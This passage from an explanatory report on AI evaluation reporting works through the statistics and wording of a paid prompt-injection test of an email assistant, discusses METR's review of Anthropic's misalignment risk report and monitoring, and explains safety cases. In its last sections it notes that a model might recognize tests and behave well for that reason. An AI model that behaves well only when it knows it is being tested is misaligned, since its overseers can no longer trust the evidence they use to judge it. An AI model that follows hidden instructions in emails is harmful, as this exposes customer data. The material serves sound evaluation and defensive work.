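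The rate is 2/60, or 3.3%. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the true rate p at which two or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ + 60p(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 1770p²(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 11.5%

The lower end is the rate at which two or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰ − 60p(1 − p)⁵⁹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.4%

If the 60 scenarios are a random sample of similar attacks, the data are compatible with an attack success rate anywhere from about one in 250 to one in nine.

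A poor headline would be "Independent test: assistant blocks 98% of attacks". The arithmetic is correct, because 293 of the 300 runs failed. But the headline treats five repeats of a scenario as five different attacks and extends the result to attacks of every kind. It also leaves out that the vendor paid. A better headline is "Hidden instructions hijacked the email assistant in 2 of 60 test scenarios". The full statement takes 116 words:

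> An outside laboratory, paid by the vendor, tested version 3.1 in October 2026 with refunds switched off. Hidden instructions in emails hijacked the assistant in 2 of the laboratory's 60 scenarios (3.3%; 95% interval for similar scenarios: 0.4% to 11.5%). One successful attack leaked customer data. The laboratory ran each scenario five times and counted it as a hijack if any run succeeded. The automated scorer missed 3 of 50 known successful attacks. The attackers did not adapt their attacks to this version. The test did not cover attachments, stored memory or malicious staff. The result can inform a trial in which staff approve every reply, but not automatic sending or refunds. It expires on April 30, 2027, or sooner if the model, prompt or tools change.

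The interval doesn't account for successes the scorer missed. With only 300 runs, the laboratory could have people read every transcript, which would be better than publishing an error rate for the scorer.

The vendor will probably repair the two weaknesses and ask for a retest. If none of the same 60 attacks works in the retest, the formula for a clean result gives a 95% upper bound of 4.9%. But that bound no longer applies to similar attacks, because the developers have seen the scenarios and may have fixed only those two weaknesses. The new report should state that the vendor knew the attacks, or the laboratory should write new ones.

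The statement should appear directly below the headline, in type of the same size. If it were in an appendix, screenshots and sales pages that show the score would leave it out. NIST already requires a notice from vendors that cite its face recognition results. A laboratory's contract could go further and require the vendor to put the statement next to the score wherever it uses the score. A skill directory with room for only one line could print "Hijacked in 2 of 60 test scenarios; for drafts only; version 3.1, until April 2027" instead of "Pass".

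### METR's review of a risk report

Some evaluations end in a judgment instead of a rate, and evaluators can state the limits of a judgment too. METR's October 2026 review covered a section of Anthropic's risk report about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

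METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR also described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

"METR agrees that the risk is low" would be an accurate summary, but it would leave out METR's reason, which readers need to judge when the conclusion might no longer hold. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, a much more capable model needs a new assessment even if every safeguard stays in place.

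### Boilerplate, secrecy and length

One objection to limits statements is that they turn into boilerplate, as many disclaimers already have, including the one for Cisco's leaderboard. Editors can check for this by pasting each sentence into a report on a different product. If the sentence is still true there, it probably tells the reader little about this product. "AI systems may make mistakes" would fail this check, while "the test did not cover attachments" would pass until someone tested attachments.

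Even specific wording may not change what buyers do, so publishers should test it on readers. For example, they could ask a buyer whether the email assistant's statement supports automatic refunds.

Disclosure can also help attackers. Anyone can copy a working attack prompt once it is published, and a list of untested features suggests where to look for weaknesses. AMTSO advises testers either to redact dangerous details or to follow responsible disclosure, which normally means giving the vendor time to fix a problem first. It also advises them to keep the prompts and logs for vendor review and independent verification. The report can give the category of an attack, its success count and its consequences without printing the prompt. Vendors will sometimes have good reason to delay publishing even those details, but a buyer who is about to connect a payment system needs to know if nobody has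 tested it.

Redaction can give readers too favorable a picture of a developer's safeguards. Examples redacted from the public version of Anthropic's risk report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. When a developer withholds evidence, an outside reviewer who has seen it should state whether it strengthens or weakens the public conclusion.

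A statement of limits can also be too long. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* rates the reliability of benchmarks using 57 ways they can fail and 196 ways to reduce those risks. Few people approving a purchase would read a discussion of all 57, and most would struggle with Kaur's 22 fields. NIST expects procurement specialists and business decision-makers to use evaluation reports alongside technical staff, so one format is unlikely to suit everyone. The short statement can stay beside the score, with the complete methods, counts and template in a technical report for those who want to check it. But the short statement must include any limit that could change the decision, such as the test leaving out refunds.

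### Safety cases

Even a well-written limits statement describes only one test. Engineers start a safety case from the decision to be made and use several kinds of evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They break the main claim into smaller claims and attach evidence to each, so a reviewer can see which parts of the argument are weak.

For the email assistant, the main claim might be that it can safely draft replies if staff approve each one. That claim depends on at least three smaller ones.

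| Claim | Evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions rarely hijack the assistant | The attacks succeeded in 2 of 60 scenarios | A test with attackers who adapt |
| A hijacked assistant can't send anything without approval | A check of its permissions and a test of the sending function | A search for other ways out, such as links that load automatically |
| Staff notice harmful drafts | None so far | A trial with realistic drafts and normal workloads |

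The argument could fail on its last claim. In the study that compared Claude Code's auto mode with human reviewers, paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Customer service staff may do better with emails than those testers did with commands, but the vendor can't assume they will. A lower attack success rate in the first row would not fix this weakness. A developer who has only a score might keep working on the model when the approval screen is what needs improving.

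Safety cases are also better suited to rare failures. When no practical benchmark could show that a failure is rare enough, a developer can argue from other evidence, such as strict permissions or limits on the size of a refund. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that safety cases include measurements over time in realistic workflows, which would help in assessing the effects of the assistant's memory. Kaur sees the two approaches as complementary. A safety case combines evidence, while the calculations in Kaur's template show how much weight a single test deserves.

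More evidence doesn't always make a safety case stronger. Suppose a clean result on each of three tests would cut the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of ten. If the tests were independent, three clean results would cut the odds by a factor of a thousand. But if the model recognizes all three as tests and behaves well for that reason, the three results might cut the odds little more than one would. Kaur makes this point formally, using a theorem that limits how much information can pass through a shared bottleneck. A safety case that cites several behavioral tests should therefore explain why the same mistake, or the same trick by the model, would not affect them all.

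A developer who wants to release a product has a reason to write a persuasive safety case, and a neat diagram can make weak evidence look strong. Someone with access to the underlying evidence and no stake in the release should review the case, as METR did with Anthropic's report. Such a review takes too much time and expertise for decisions like choosing between two system prompts or installing a tool that formats spreadsheets, where a count of successful attacks and a short limits statement are usually enough. The retailer should ask for a safety case before connecting the email assistant to a system that can pay out money.
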